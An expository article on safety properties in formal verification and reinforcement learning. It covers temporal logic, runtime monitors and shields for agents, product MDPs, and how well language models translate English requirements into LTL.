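# Safety properties as constraints on reinforcement-learning and planning agents

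## What a safety property of an agent's behaviour is

A safety property is a requirement that some particular bad thing never happens while a system runs. Examples are "the robot never drives into water" and "the program never sends a message after it has read a private file". If a system violates the requirement, it does so within finitely many steps, and nothing it does later can undo the violation. The term is technical and has little to do with how much harm is at stake. A ban on turning left twice in a row is a safety property, while "the ambulance eventually arrives" is not.

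The idea of a safety property comes from the study of concurrent programs, where several processes run at once and their steps can interleave in too many ways to test. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished two kinds of claim that a programmer has to prove: that something will not happen (safety) and that something must happen (liveness). In one of Lamport's examples, a producer puts messages into a buffer of limited size and a consumer takes them out. The safety properties are that the producer never adds to a full buffer and the consumer never takes from an empty one. Researchers published exact definitions in the 1980s, and reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, uses them almost unchanged.

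### States, actions and traces

The standard model of an agent's task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, one or more initial states, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

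*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), which presents a method for training agents under safety constraints, uses the example of a robot on a nine-by-nine grid. The robot has 81 states, one per cell, and five actions: left, right, up, down and stay. The floor is slippery, so with probability 0.1 another action, picked at random, replaces the one the robot chose. The robot gets a reward of 1 at coloured cells. Other cells are labelled "bomb", which only means that the robot should not be there. Suppose also that some cells are water and that one of the coloured cells is a dock.

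A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest kind assigns each state a probability distribution over actions. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Running a policy in the MDP produces a trajectory, the sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$ of states and actions.

Requirements rarely mention coordinates. They mention facts such as "on a bomb" or "at the dock", and each such true-or-false fact is a label. A labelling function $L$ gives the set of labels that hold in each state, and the trace of a trajectory is the sequence $L(s_0)\,L(s_1)\,L(s_2)\ldots$ A robot that starts on plain ground, spends two steps on a bomb, crosses another plain cell and docks has the trace

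$$\varnothing\ \{\text{bomb}\}\ \{\text{bomb}\}\ \varnothing\ \{\text{dock}\}\ \ldots$$

Labels on actions work the same way. By convention, a run that ends repeats its last state forever, so every trace is infinite and fewer cases need separate treatment. Even very different runs can have the same trace, and no property of traces can distinguish them.

### Bad prefixes, and the contrast with liveness

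A property is a set of traces, namely the allowed ones. It is a safety property if every trace outside the set has a bad prefix: a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into the set. Write $\Sigma$ for the collection of possible label sets, $\Sigma^*$ and $\Sigma^\omega$ for the finite and infinite sequences over it, and $\sigma_{[..i]}$ for the first $i$ steps of the trace $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property exactly when, for every infinite trace $\sigma$,

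$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\; \forall \beta \in \Sigma^\omega : \; \sigma_{[..i]}\,\beta \notin P .$$

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives this definition. The bad thing can be anything, as long as it occurs at an identifiable point.

Their paper's main business was the other half of Lamport's pair. $P$ is a liveness property if every finite beginning still has some continuation inside $P$:

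$$\forall \alpha \in \Sigma^* \;\; \exists \beta \in \Sigma^\omega : \; \alpha\beta \in P .$$

"The robot eventually reaches the dock" is a liveness property. A robot that has wandered for a million steps may still dock on the next one, so no finite observation can refute the claim. "The robot returns to the dock infinitely often" is also a liveness property, and its good thing is an infinite collection of visits rather than something that happens at one moment.

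Adding a deadline to an "eventually" requirement makes it a safety property. In the tutorial *Session 9 Liveness* (2024), Lamport responds to the complaint that "eventually" might mean a billion years by noting that "within a billion years" is a safety property, since a finite stretch of the run is enough to refute it. Likewise, "the robot docks within fifty steps" is a safety property whose bad prefixes are the fifty-step runs in which the robot never docks. Many requirements that people loosely call progress requirements have an unstated deadline, and they become safety properties once someone states it.

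### Every property splits in two

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is "reach the dock without touching water". An agent that touches water on the way violates this requirement at a definite step, but an agent that stays on dry land forever without reaching the dock violates it at no particular step. Alpern and Schneider proved that every trace property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

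Their proof uses a natural topology on traces, in which safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets, but the argument also works without topology. Given $P$, let $\bar P$ contain every trace whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in $P$. This is the strictest safety property that contains $P$, because it excludes only traces with a finite beginning that has no continuation in $P$. Let $L$ contain everything in $P$ together with everything outside $\bar P$. The intersection of $\bar P$ and $L$ is then exactly $P$.

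We still have to show that $L$ is a liveness property, meaning that every finite beginning $\alpha$ has a continuation in $L$. If some continuation of $\alpha$ lies in $P$, it also lies in $L$. If none does, every continuation of $\alpha$ lies outside $\bar P$ and therefore in $L$.

For the robot, $\bar P$ is "no water before the dock". A robot that stays dry and never docks satisfies it. The natural liveness half is "the robot eventually docks", and the two together give back the original requirement. The $L$ in the proof instead admits robots that dock dry and robots that touch water before docking, whether or not they ever dock. Its intersection with $\bar P$ is the same, so the liveness half is not unique. This makes little difference for enforcement, because the half to give an enforcer is $\bar P$, which the construction identifies.

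### Invariants and properties that need memory

The simplest safety property is an invariant, a condition on single states that must hold in all of them. For example, "the robot is never on a bomb" is an invariant, because the robot's current cell is enough to tell whether it has just broken the rule.

In a grid-world experiment in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the robot must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The shortest bad prefixes for this rule end in $\{\text{bomb}\}\{\text{bomb}\}\{\text{bomb}\}$. The rule is still a safety property, since the violation happens at a definite moment, the third consecutive step on a bomb. But it is not an invariant, because whether the robot violates it depends on the previous two steps as well as the current one.

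The difference affects the agent as well as its observer. Suppose the robot has a reason to spend exactly two steps on a bomb cell. A policy that depends only on the current cell must choose "stay" with the same probability on both steps, so it cannot reliably stay once and then leave. Goodall and Belardinelli note that, for properties more complex than invariants, such memoryless policies may miss the required level of safety or give up reward to reach it.

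Such a rule can be made an invariant again by adding just enough of the past to the state. For the two-step rule, it is enough to add a counter of consecutive bomb steps, and the invariant is that the counter never reaches three. Temporal logic and finite automata provide a systematic way to do this. However, the added memory multiplies the number of states. One of Goodall and Belardinelli's rules requires a robot that has stepped on a bomb to reach a medic cell and remain there for two steps, all within ten steps, and tracking it takes 22 memory states. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a rule with a 22-state memory turns a grid of 225 cells into a problem with 4,950 states. That is still small for a computer, but a memory of that size would also multiply the number of states in a large problem by 22.

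### Why a monitor can enforce these properties and few others

A safety violation happens at a definite step, so a monitor that inspects each step just before the agent executes it can halt the agent when that step would complete a bad prefix. Schneider (2000), writing with operating-system kernels and firewalls in mind, showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that every rule a monitor can enforce by only watching and halting is a safety property.

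The monitor observes only the run so far, so its verdict cannot depend on other runs that might have happened or on how this one will continue. If it would reject a finite run as it stands, it must also reject every extension of that run, even one that would have turned out well, because the agent might stop at any moment and leave the run in its unacceptable form. Any rejection must also come after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions describe a set of runs in which every violation has a bad prefix.

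Schneider's standard example is the rule "no Send after FileRead". The monitor needs two states. It allows every action until the program reads a file, and after that it blocks only sends. Basin et al. (2012), who refine Schneider's setting, place in the same class history-based access control, in which what someone may do now depends on what they did before. Several monitors running side by side enforce all their rules at once, so a long rulebook can have a separate monitor for each rule.

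The converse of Schneider's result is false, because a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Halting the program doesn't enforce this rule, since time keeps passing. The same problem arises for agents whenever their environment keeps changing after they stop. In a media-streaming task that Goodall and Belardinelli use, a data buffer must never become empty, but packets drain from it with probability 0.7 at every step, whatever the agent does, so the buffer would empty if the agent were switched off.

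Slippery floors cause a milder version of the problem. A robot next to water may slide in whichever action it picks, so the last useful moment to intervene was when it approached the edge. A bad prefix marks the step at which the violation happens, which can be well after the step at which it became unavoidable. Shields, components that block or replace an agent's actions, have to compute that earlier step from a model of the environment.

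Replacing actions may also extend what a monitor can do. Schneider treats replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one as not materially different from halting. Later work proved that monitors that can suppress and insert actions can enforce some properties outside the safety class. This is less surprising for a robot than for a program, because a monitor that can steer a robot could drive it to the dock.

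### What falls outside

Safety properties do not cover liveness. In Schneider's example, once a customer has paid, the seller may take no action other than delivering the service. A halting monitor can enforce that restriction, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because a seller who stops has produced no bad prefix.

Rules that compare several runs also fall outside the definition, and these include most rules about secrets. One example is the rule that confidential inputs must have no effect on what an outsider observes. A single run cannot satisfy or violate this rule, because it depends on whether the outsider would have seen the same thing had the secret been different. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for such requirements. While a trace property is a set of traces, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of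 the systems that are acceptable as wholes.

Their example of how differently hyperproperties behave is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three at random or by some unspecified means. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If some of the system's options are removed so that it always outputs the secret bit, it leaks the secret, even though every remaining run was possible before. An enforcer also removes runs when it blocks actions. This never breaks a safety property, but it can violate a hyperproperty. In practice, monitors protect secrets by enforcing a stricter safety property instead, such as "no Send after FileRead", which also blocks innocent messages.

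"The mean response time in each run is under one second" is a property of traces, but "the mean response time over all runs is under one second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough of the others are fast.

Bounds on probability are not safety properties either, for a similar reason. One constraint in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* requires that the robot avoid bombs forever with probability above 0.5. "Avoid bombs forever" is a safety property, and a run violates it if the robot lands on a bomb. But the bound is a claim about the policy and the environment together, so one such run does not refute it. Most probabilistic guarantees in reinforcement learning likewise bound the probability that a safety property holds.

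### The agent that does nothing

Lamport points out that a program trivially satisfies mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes never occupy a critical section of code at once, if no process ever enters the section. Similarly, on a floor that does not slip, the grid-world robot never touches water and never stands on a bomb, for one step or for three, if it starts on a plain cell and always chooses "stay", but it also never docks. The reason to act has to come from something other than the safety property, such as a reward, a planner's goal or the liveness half of the specification.

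A monitor can enforce a deadline without getting the robot to the dock. An idle robot does violate "dock within fifty steps", but Schneider's account allows runs to simply end, so a monitor that halts the robot at step 49 has prevented the violation.

Inaction can also be unsafe. In the media-streaming task, the agent receives a penalty of 1 each time it chooses the fast refill and none when it chooses the slow one. Goodall and Belardinelli report that an ordinary learner with no safety constraint hardly ever chose the fast refill. Its average return was −0.017 over episodes of 40 steps, and its measured probability of keeping the buffer from emptying was zero. Another learner chose the fast refill at every step, which kept the buffer safe every time but incurred the full penalty of 40. Goodall and Belardinelli's method met the required safety level of 0.96 with a total penalty of about 22.

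The more common failure appears in the bridge-crossing task, where a robot on a slightly slippery 20-by-20 grid earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and must avoid lava with probability at least 0.95. Three standard algorithms for learning under constraints, CPO, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, ended training with an average reward of zero and safety probabilities of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94. Judged on safety alone, two of the three would pass. *RECREG*'s model-free version scored 0.998 on both reward and safety, so it was safer than the robots that never crossed. A likely reason is that reaching the goal ends the episode, while a robot that stays on the grid for all 400 steps has many more chances to slip.

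## Writing the requirement and turning it into a monitor

Turning an English rule into a working monitor takes six steps:

1. Choose labels that the monitor can observe at every step.
2. State the rule in English, precisely enough to settle borderline cases.
3. Write the rule in temporal logic.
4. Check that the formula is a safety property, and that traces can both satisfy it and violate it.
5. Test the formula on traces that should pass and traces that should fail.
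6. Compile the formula into an automaton.

Software can do the sixth step and most of the fourth, but it cannot catch every mistake in the first three. An uncaught mistake in those steps produces a monitor that correctly enforces the wrong rule.

### Labels and wording

A monitor can only react to labels whose values it receives in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* includes an experiment with the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The learner saw only screen images, but the labels for depth, oxygen and divers came from the simulator's internal state. Outside a simulator, a sensor or classifier has to supply the labels, and any errors it makes carry over to the monitor.

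Each label should stand for one fact, stated positively. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), six language models formalised software requirements. The models often invented one label for "connection successful" and another for "connection unsuccessful". The logic allows both labels to be true at once, which using a single label and its negation would rule out. The models also tended to combine several conditions in one label, which makes it hard to reuse in other rules.

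The choice of labels can change the rule. Take the grid-world rule that allows the robot at most two steps in a row on a bomb. If the label "bomb" is true on every bomb cell, a robot that moves from one bomb cell to the next is still on a bomb, and its third consecutive step on bomb cells violates the rule. If the rule is meant to stop the robot lingering on one particular cell, each bomb cell needs its own label. The English requirement should also specify whether the step of arrival counts and whether "within 30 steps" starts from the triggering step or the one after it, because the formula will fix both choices either way.

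### The operators of linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds a few operators about time to the usual "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "if … then" ($\rightarrow$). A formula is true or false at a position in a trace. Write $\sigma, i \models \varphi$ when the formula $\varphi$ is true at position $i$ of the trace $\sigma$. A label is true at $i$ if it belongs to the label set there. The main operators are "next" ($X$), "always" ($G$, for "globally"), "eventually" ($F$, for "finally") and "until" ($U$):

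$$
\begin{aligned}
\sigma,i \models X\varphi \;&\Leftrightarrow\; \sigma,i+1 \models \varphi \\
\sigma,i \models G\varphi \;&\Leftrightarrow\; \sigma,j \models \varphi \text{ for every } j \ge i \\
\sigma,i \models F\varphi \;&\Leftrightarrow\; \sigma,j \models \varphi \text{ for some } j \ge i \\
\sigma,i \models \varphi\,U\,\psi \;&\Leftrightarrow\; \sigma,j \models \psi \text{ for some } j \ge i, \text{ and } \sigma,k \models \varphi \text{ whenever } i \le k < j
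\end{aligned}
$$

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the trace's first position, so $\neg\text{bomb}$ only forbids the robot from starting on a bomb. To forbid it from ever being on one, we write $G\,\neg\text{bomb}$.

"Until" is stricter than the English word, because $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ requires $\psi$ to happen at some point. The formula $\neg\text{water}\;U\;\text{dock}$ therefore requires the robot to dock, so it is more than a safety property. The "weak until" operator $\varphi\,W\,\psi$, defined as $(\varphi\,U\,\psi) \vee G\varphi$, drops this requirement. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of how people misunderstand LTL, asked subjects whether given traces satisfied given formulas. Their most common mistake in all three rounds was reading $U$ as weak until.

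Most safety rules fit one of a few patterns. In the table, $X^n$ means $n$ copies of $X$, and $F^{\le k}b$ means that $b$ is true now or within the next $k$ steps. The last column gives the number of states in the smallest monitor, including one for "violated".

| Rule in English | LTL | Monitor states |
|---|---|---|
| Never $a$ | $G\,\neg a$ | 2 |
| No $b$ before the first $a$ | $\neg b\;W\;a$ | 3 |
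| Once $a$ has happened, never $b$ afterwards | $G(a \rightarrow X\,G\,\neg b)$ | 3 |
| At most $n$ steps of $a$ in a row | $G\,\neg(a \wedge Xa \wedge \dots \wedge X^n a)$ | $n+2$ |
| After $a$, $b$ within $k$ steps | $G(a \rightarrow F^{\le k}\,b)$ | $k+2$ |
| When $a$ starts, it lasts at least $n$ steps | $G((\neg a \wedge Xa) \rightarrow (X^2a \wedge \dots \wedge X^n a))$ | $n+2$ |

The formulas also determine whether borderline cases are violations, such as a step labelled with both $a$ and $b$. The second and third rows both allow such a step, but the third would not without its $X$.

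### Looking backwards

Many rules are easier to state in terms of what has already happened. Past-time LTL has mirror images of the usual operators: $Y\varphi$ ("yesterday") means that $\varphi$ was true at the previous step, $O\varphi$ ("once") that it has been true at some step so far, $H\varphi$ ("historically") that it has been true at every step so far, and $\varphi\,S\,\psi$ ("since") that $\psi$ was true at some point and $\varphi$ has been true ever since. The rule "no Send after FileRead" becomes

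$$G(\text{send} \rightarrow \neg\,Y\,O\,\text{read}),$$

which has the same meaning as the third row of the table, with "read" for $a$ and "send" for $b$. Rules about an agent's tool calls often look like this.

A formula made of $G$ followed by a purely past-time condition always expresses a safety property. If the condition fails at some step, the run up to that step is a bad prefix, because later steps cannot change that failure. Conversely, every safety property that LTL can express can be written in this form.

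Past-time formulas are also easy to monitor, because one stored bit per past operator is enough. For $O\,\text{read}$, the new bit is "read is true now, or the old bit was true". For $\varphi\,S\,\psi$, it is "$\psi$ is true now, or $\varphi$ is true now and the old bit was true". The monitor for a formula with $m$ past operators therefore needs at most $2^m$ states, plus the violation state.

### Deadlines

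A Seaquest player might ask that the submarine surface eventually after it collects a diver, $G(\text{diver} \rightarrow F\,\text{surface})$. This is a liveness property. Goodall and Belardinelli instead trained an agent under the rule $G(\text{diver} \rightarrow F^{\le 30}\,\text{surface})$. The bounded operator abbreviates a long "or",

$$F^{\le 30}\,\text{surface} \;=\; \text{surface} \vee X\,\text{surface} \vee \dots \vee X^{30}\,\text{surface},$$

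so the formula no longer contains an unlimited "eventually". Its shortest bad prefix is a step with a diver on board and the submarine under water, followed by 30 more steps without surfacing.

The monitor for this rule is a countdown. It has one state for "no deadline running" and 30 for the number of steps left, from 30 down to 1. That makes 31 states, or 32 with the violation state. (Goodall and Belardinelli give 31 in their main text and 32 in their appendix.) One countdown is enough however many divers the submarine picks up, because surfacing by the earliest deadline also meets all the later ones.

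### Checking and testing the formula

A formula is a safety property if its only temporal operators are $X$, $G$ and $W$ once every "not" has been moved directly in front of a label. Every row of the table passes this test. A formula that fails may still be a safety property. For example, $(a\,U\,b) \vee G\,a$ fails because it contains $U$, but it is equivalent to $a\,W\,b$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* points to a 2001 algorithm by Kupferman and Vardi that decides whether such a formula is a safety property and builds the automaton.

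When the answer is no, the requirement usually contains a goal as well as a restriction. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) translates the instruction to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2 into $F\,\text{street}_5 \wedge G\,\neg\text{lot}_2$. Only the restriction, $G\,\neg\text{lot}_2$, goes to the monitor.

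A safety property is useless if no trace satisfies it or if every trace does, and programs can check for both. One of Goodall and Belardinelli's rules requires a robot that steps onto a bomb to remain there for one further step, and their appendix gives it as $(\neg B \wedge XB) \rightarrow XB$. Every trace satisfies this formula, because its conclusion is already part of its condition. The intended formula is presumably $G((\neg B \wedge XB) \rightarrow XXB)$, the last row of the table with $n = 2$. That formula needs four monitor states, which is the number they report, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

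Checks of this kind cannot show that the formula means what its author wanted. For that, somebody has to write down short traces, decide from the English alone which should pass, and compare. For the bomb rule, four traces already catch a good deal, with $b$ for a step on a bomb, a dot for any other step, and plain ground after the last symbol:

- $b\,b\,\cdot$ should pass, and fails if the author miscounted by one.
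- $b\,b\,b$ should fail.
- $b\,b\,\cdot\,b$ should pass, and fails if the formula limits the total number of bomb steps instead of the steps in a row.
- $\cdot\,b\,b\,b$ should fail, and passes if the author forgot the outer $G$, since the formula then covers only the first three steps.

### Letting a language model translate

Few people who know what a robot should avoid can also write LTL. When people translated English sentences into LTL in *Little Tricky Logic*, 28% to 47% of their answers were wrong, depending on the round. This makes language models an attractive alternative to writing LTL by hand, and several groups tested them on this task in 2025 and 2026.

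In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated random formulas, turned them into English with fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the results to produce 5,900 sentence-formula pairs. A translation from English back into a formula counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 68% correct from instructions alone and 69% with a few examples in the prompt. GPT-5.5 scored 63% and 67%. Accuracy was lower for formulas with larger automata and more deeply nested operators, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less.

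These formulas nest up to nine temporal operators, which makes them stranger than most real rules. Newcomb and Ochoa used 15 requirements from real software documents, asked each model five times, and judged the answers by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on 83% of single attempts and GPT 5-mini, the weakest, on 63%. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are probably out of date. Newcomb and Ochoa expect the kinds of mistake to outlast the ranking of the models.

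Connecting words to labels is a separate difficulty. When Bayat and colleagues replaced abstract labels with coloured regions and phrased the sentences as instructions to a robot, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell to 48%. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) scored formulas on good traces, which they should accept, and bad traces, which they should reject. In one test configuration, for a traffic-light system, 62% of the formulas accepted the good traces and 59% rejected the bad ones, but only 37% did both. Testing on good traces alone would have put the success rate at 62% instead of 37%.

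Automatic sanity checks miss many translation errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trained a translator with these checks as part of its reward. Of the translator's formulas, 86% were satisfiable and not always true, but only 28% had the same meaning as the reference formula, so more than half passed the checks but were wrong.

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) withholds a formula when its translation looks too suspicious. It translates the formula back into English and compares it with the original, translates the original several times and checks whether the results agree, then combines the two checks into one score. The threshold for withholding is set on examples with known answers, which bounds the average rate at which wrong formulas get through, provided that new instructions resemble the examples. But when GPT-5.2 wrote formulas about numerical signals, each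 check on its own rated a wrong translation as more suspicious than a right one only about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With such weak scores, the system has to withhold many correct translations to keep the wrong ones out.

A safer approach is to restrict what the translator can produce. Schön and colleagues use a small classifier to answer fixed questions, such as whether the instruction forbids any place and which one, and then fill in a ready-made pattern, so every output is a well-formed formula. In a test on instructions for a mine rover, their translators made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate language model fine-tuned for comparison, and used about a tenth of the time and energy. The classifier can still pick the wrong pattern, but a person can check a filled-in pattern far more easily than an arbitrary formula.

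### Two mistranslations and the traces that expose them

One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows manual override except under two special operating conditions. Only 17% of single attempts got it right. GPT-5-mini produced

$$G((a \wedge \neg e \wedge \neg h) \rightarrow X p),$$

where $a$ means that an automatic mode is active, $e$ and $h$ are the two special conditions, and $p$ means that override is permitted. The formula has the implication the wrong way round. It demands override in ordinary conditions and demands nothing when $e$ or $h$ is true, because an "if … then" with a false condition counts as true. The trace that exposes it is $\{a,e,p\}\,\{a,e,p\}\ldots$, in which override is permitted throughout a forbidden period. The formula accepts this trace. The prohibition itself is $G((e \vee h) \rightarrow \neg p)$, which rejects the trace at its first step. Newcomb and Ochoa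 counted 23 formulas among the 450 that could come out true while the requirement was being broken. In a monitor, an error of this kind raises no alarm.

The other mistake is to leave out the outer "always". Suppose someone asks for "if the agent reads a private file, it must never send a message afterwards" and gets

$$\text{read} \rightarrow X\,G\,\neg\text{send}.$$

This formula applies only if the agent reads the file on the first step. The trace $\varnothing\,\{\text{read}\}\,\{\text{send}\}\ldots$ satisfies the formula but breaks the rule. Putting $G$ ("always") in front fixes this. *Little Tricky Logic* lists the assumption that "always" is implied among the misconceptions it names.

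Part of the problem is that the English can be ambiguous. One example in Bayat and colleagues' prompt pairs "if prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" with a formula that has no outer $G$. The formula is correct if the sentence is about the first step only, but most people would read the sentence as applying whenever prop_1 becomes true. Some of the errors they counted may therefore be reasonable readings. After inspecting the sentences that every model had failed on, they rewrote 29% of all their paraphrases, and average accuracy rose by about ten percentage points.

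### Compiling the bomb rule

The bomb rule is $G\,\neg(\text{bomb} \wedge X\,\text{bomb} \wedge XX\,\text{bomb})$. To build its monitor by hand, ask which histories it has to keep apart. Two finite beginnings can share a state if exactly the same continuations would lead to a violation after each. For this rule the count of consecutive bomb steps is enough, so the monitor has four states:

| State | Meaning | Next step not on a bomb | Next step on a bomb |
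|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | Last step not on a bomb, or no steps yet | $q_0$ | $q_1$ |
| $q_1$ | One step on a bomb | $q_0$ | $q_2$ |
| $q_2$ | Two steps in a row on a bomb | $q_0$ | $q_3$ |
| $q_3$ | Rule violated | $q_3$ | $q_3$ |

The monitor starts in $q_0$ before it has read anything. On the trace $\cdot\,b\,b\,\cdot\,\cdot$ it moves through $q_0, q_1, q_2, q_0, q_0$ without a violation. On $\cdot\,b\,b\,\cdot\,b\,b\,b$ it moves through $q_0, q_1, q_2, q_0, q_1, q_2, q_3$. The plain cell on the fourth step resets the count, so the violation comes on the seventh. The monitor cannot leave $q_3$, as the definition of a bad prefix requires.

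Monitors in published experiments are mostly small. Goodall and Belardinelli's have 2 states for simple invariants and between 4 and 32 for their other rules. But a slight change of wording can make a monitor much larger. The rule "surface within 30 steps of collecting a diver" needs 32 states. If the rule is instead "be at the surface exactly 30 steps after each step with a diver on board", or $G(\text{diver} \rightarrow X^{30}\,\text{surface})$, surfacing early no longer satisfies it, so the monitor has to store, for each of the last 30 steps, whether there was a diver on board. That takes $2^{30}$ states, more than a billion. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

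Monitoring several rules together can also multiply the number of states, up to the product of the individual monitors' sizes. This matters when a learner or planner has to take the combined state into account.

### The product process

The monitor follows the rule and the MDP describes the world. The product process runs them together. Its states are pairs $(s, q)$ of an environment state and a monitor state. With $\delta$ for the monitor's transition function, the product starts in $(s_0, \delta(q_0, L(s_0)))$, because the monitor reads the first label set straight away. Its transition probabilities are

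$$P^{\otimes}\big((s',q') \mid (s,q), a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Actions and rewards stay as they were. A product state is violating if its monitor state is, here $q_3$.

Suppose the robot has spent two steps on a bomb cell whose four neighbours are plain, so that the product state is $(c, q_2)$. It now chooses "left". With probability 0.9 it moves left and the monitor returns to $q_0$. With probability 0.1 it slips and takes one of the other four actions instead. One of these is "stay", so with probability 0.025 it ends up in $(c, q_3)$ and has broken the rule. If it had chosen "left" one step earlier, in $(c, q_1)$, the same slip would have taken it only to $(c, q_2)$.

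The grid has 81 cells and the monitor has 4 states, which gives 324 pairs. Most of them never occur, because the monitor cannot be in $q_1$ or $q_2$ when the robot is on a plain cell. If four of the cells are bombs and all violating pairs count as one state, 86 states are left.

The product turns any question about the rule into a question about reaching certain states. For every policy $\pi$ on the product, as Goodall and Belardinelli prove in a variant of a textbook theorem,

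$$\Pr_\pi(\text{the trace satisfies the property}) \;=\; 1 - \Pr_\pi(\text{the product reaches a violating state}).$$

Because the monitor is deterministic, each trajectory of the environment corresponds to exactly one run of the product, and that run has the same probability. The run reaches a violating state exactly when the trace has a bad prefix. By the definition of a safety property, this happens exactly when the trace violates the property. So the probability of reaching a violating state and the probability of satisfying the property add up to one.

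Reaching a set of states is one of the best understood problems about MDPs. For a fixed policy, let $x(s,q)$ be the probability of ever reaching a violating state from $(s,q)$. It is 1 in violating states, and everywhere else it is the average over the next step:

$$x(s,q) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s,q) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; x\big(s', \delta(q, L(s'))\big).$$

The answer is the smallest non-negative solution of these equations, which can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the product. The monitor's transitions now encode the original rule, including its "consecutive" and "until" conditions, so the calculation is the same as for a plain invariant.

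### Why the policy needs the monitor's state

With a policy that depends only on its current cell, the robot cannot reliably stay on a bomb for a second step and then leave. Suppose a job on a bomb cell takes exactly two steps and the floor does not slip. If the robot stays with probability $p$ each time, it finishes the job and leaves in time with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4, and it breaks the rule with probability $p^2$. If the robot may break the rule with probability at most 0.05, then $p$ can be at most 0.224, and the job succeeds at most 17% of the time. With a policy that also depends on the monitor's state, the robot can stay in $(c,q_1)$ and leave in $(c,q_2)$, so it always finishes the job and never breaks the rule.

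The missing information also hurts learning. If an algorithm's input is only the cell, "stay" is sometimes harmless and sometimes a violation, and nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* therefore gives the learner both the environment's state and the shield's state, which includes the monitor's state. The product of the environment and the shield is an ordinary MDP, so learning algorithms that converge on ordinary MDPs also converge on it. For an invariant, the monitor's state adds no information, because the monitor has only one state besides the violation state.

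For Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli left the monitor's state out of the agent's input. The agent's neural network keeps a running summary of its observations so far, and they trained it to predict violations from that summary, so it had to learn to track the 30-step deadline itself.

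## Choosing how strong the guarantee must be

A monitor determines whether one particular run has broken the rule. On a slippery floor the same policy can produce many different runs, so a requirement on the agent also has to state how many of them may break it. "The agent must not do X" has three common readings. Write $P$ for the safety property, $\tau$ for a trajectory and $c_t$ for a cost charged at step $t$. The requirement on a policy $\pi$ can then be

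$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{zero violations:}\quad & \mathrm{trace}(\tau) \in P \ \text{ for every trajectory } \tau \text{ that } \pi \text{ can produce} \\
\text{a probability limit:}\quad & \Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(\mathrm{trace}(\tau) \notin P\big) \le \varepsilon \\
\text{a cost budget:}\quad & \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \le d .
\end{aligned}
$$

Many papers state the zero-violation requirement as "a violation has probability 0". For a safety property in a finite MDP, this is equivalent to requiring that no violation can happen. A bad prefix has finitely many steps, and each possible step has a positive probability, so any violation that can happen has a positive probability.

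The other two readings can give very different results. Suppose the rule is "never on a bomb", and each step on a bomb has a cost of 1. One robot takes a shortcut across a single bomb cell in every run. Another avoids bombs in 99 runs out of 100, but gets stuck on one for 100 steps in the remaining run.

| | Shortcut robot | Sticking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Expected bomb steps per run | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
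| Probability of any violation | 1 | 0.01 |
| Zero violations | fails | fails |
| Probability limit of 0.05 | fails | passes |
| Cost budget of 1 | passes | passes |

A small enough budget for the expected number of violations also limits the probability of any violation. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) prove this in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The probability of at least one violation is at most the sum of the violation probabilities at each step, which equals the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.05 therefore guarantees a violation probability of at most 0.05. But it is stricter than necessary, because it also rejects the sticking robot, whose violation probability is only 0.01.

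The two readings coincide if a run incurs a cost of 1 when it first breaks the rule and nothing afterwards. Its total cost is then 0 or 1, so the expected cost equals the probability of violation. This holds only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a violation at the last of 500 steps counts for less than 1% of a violation at the first. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a discounted budget weakens the probability limit it is meant to imply. By their formula, a discount factor of 0.99 over 500 steps loosens the limit about thirtyfold, so an intended 1% becomes about 30%. Making the budget smaller by the same thirtyfold restores the intended limit.

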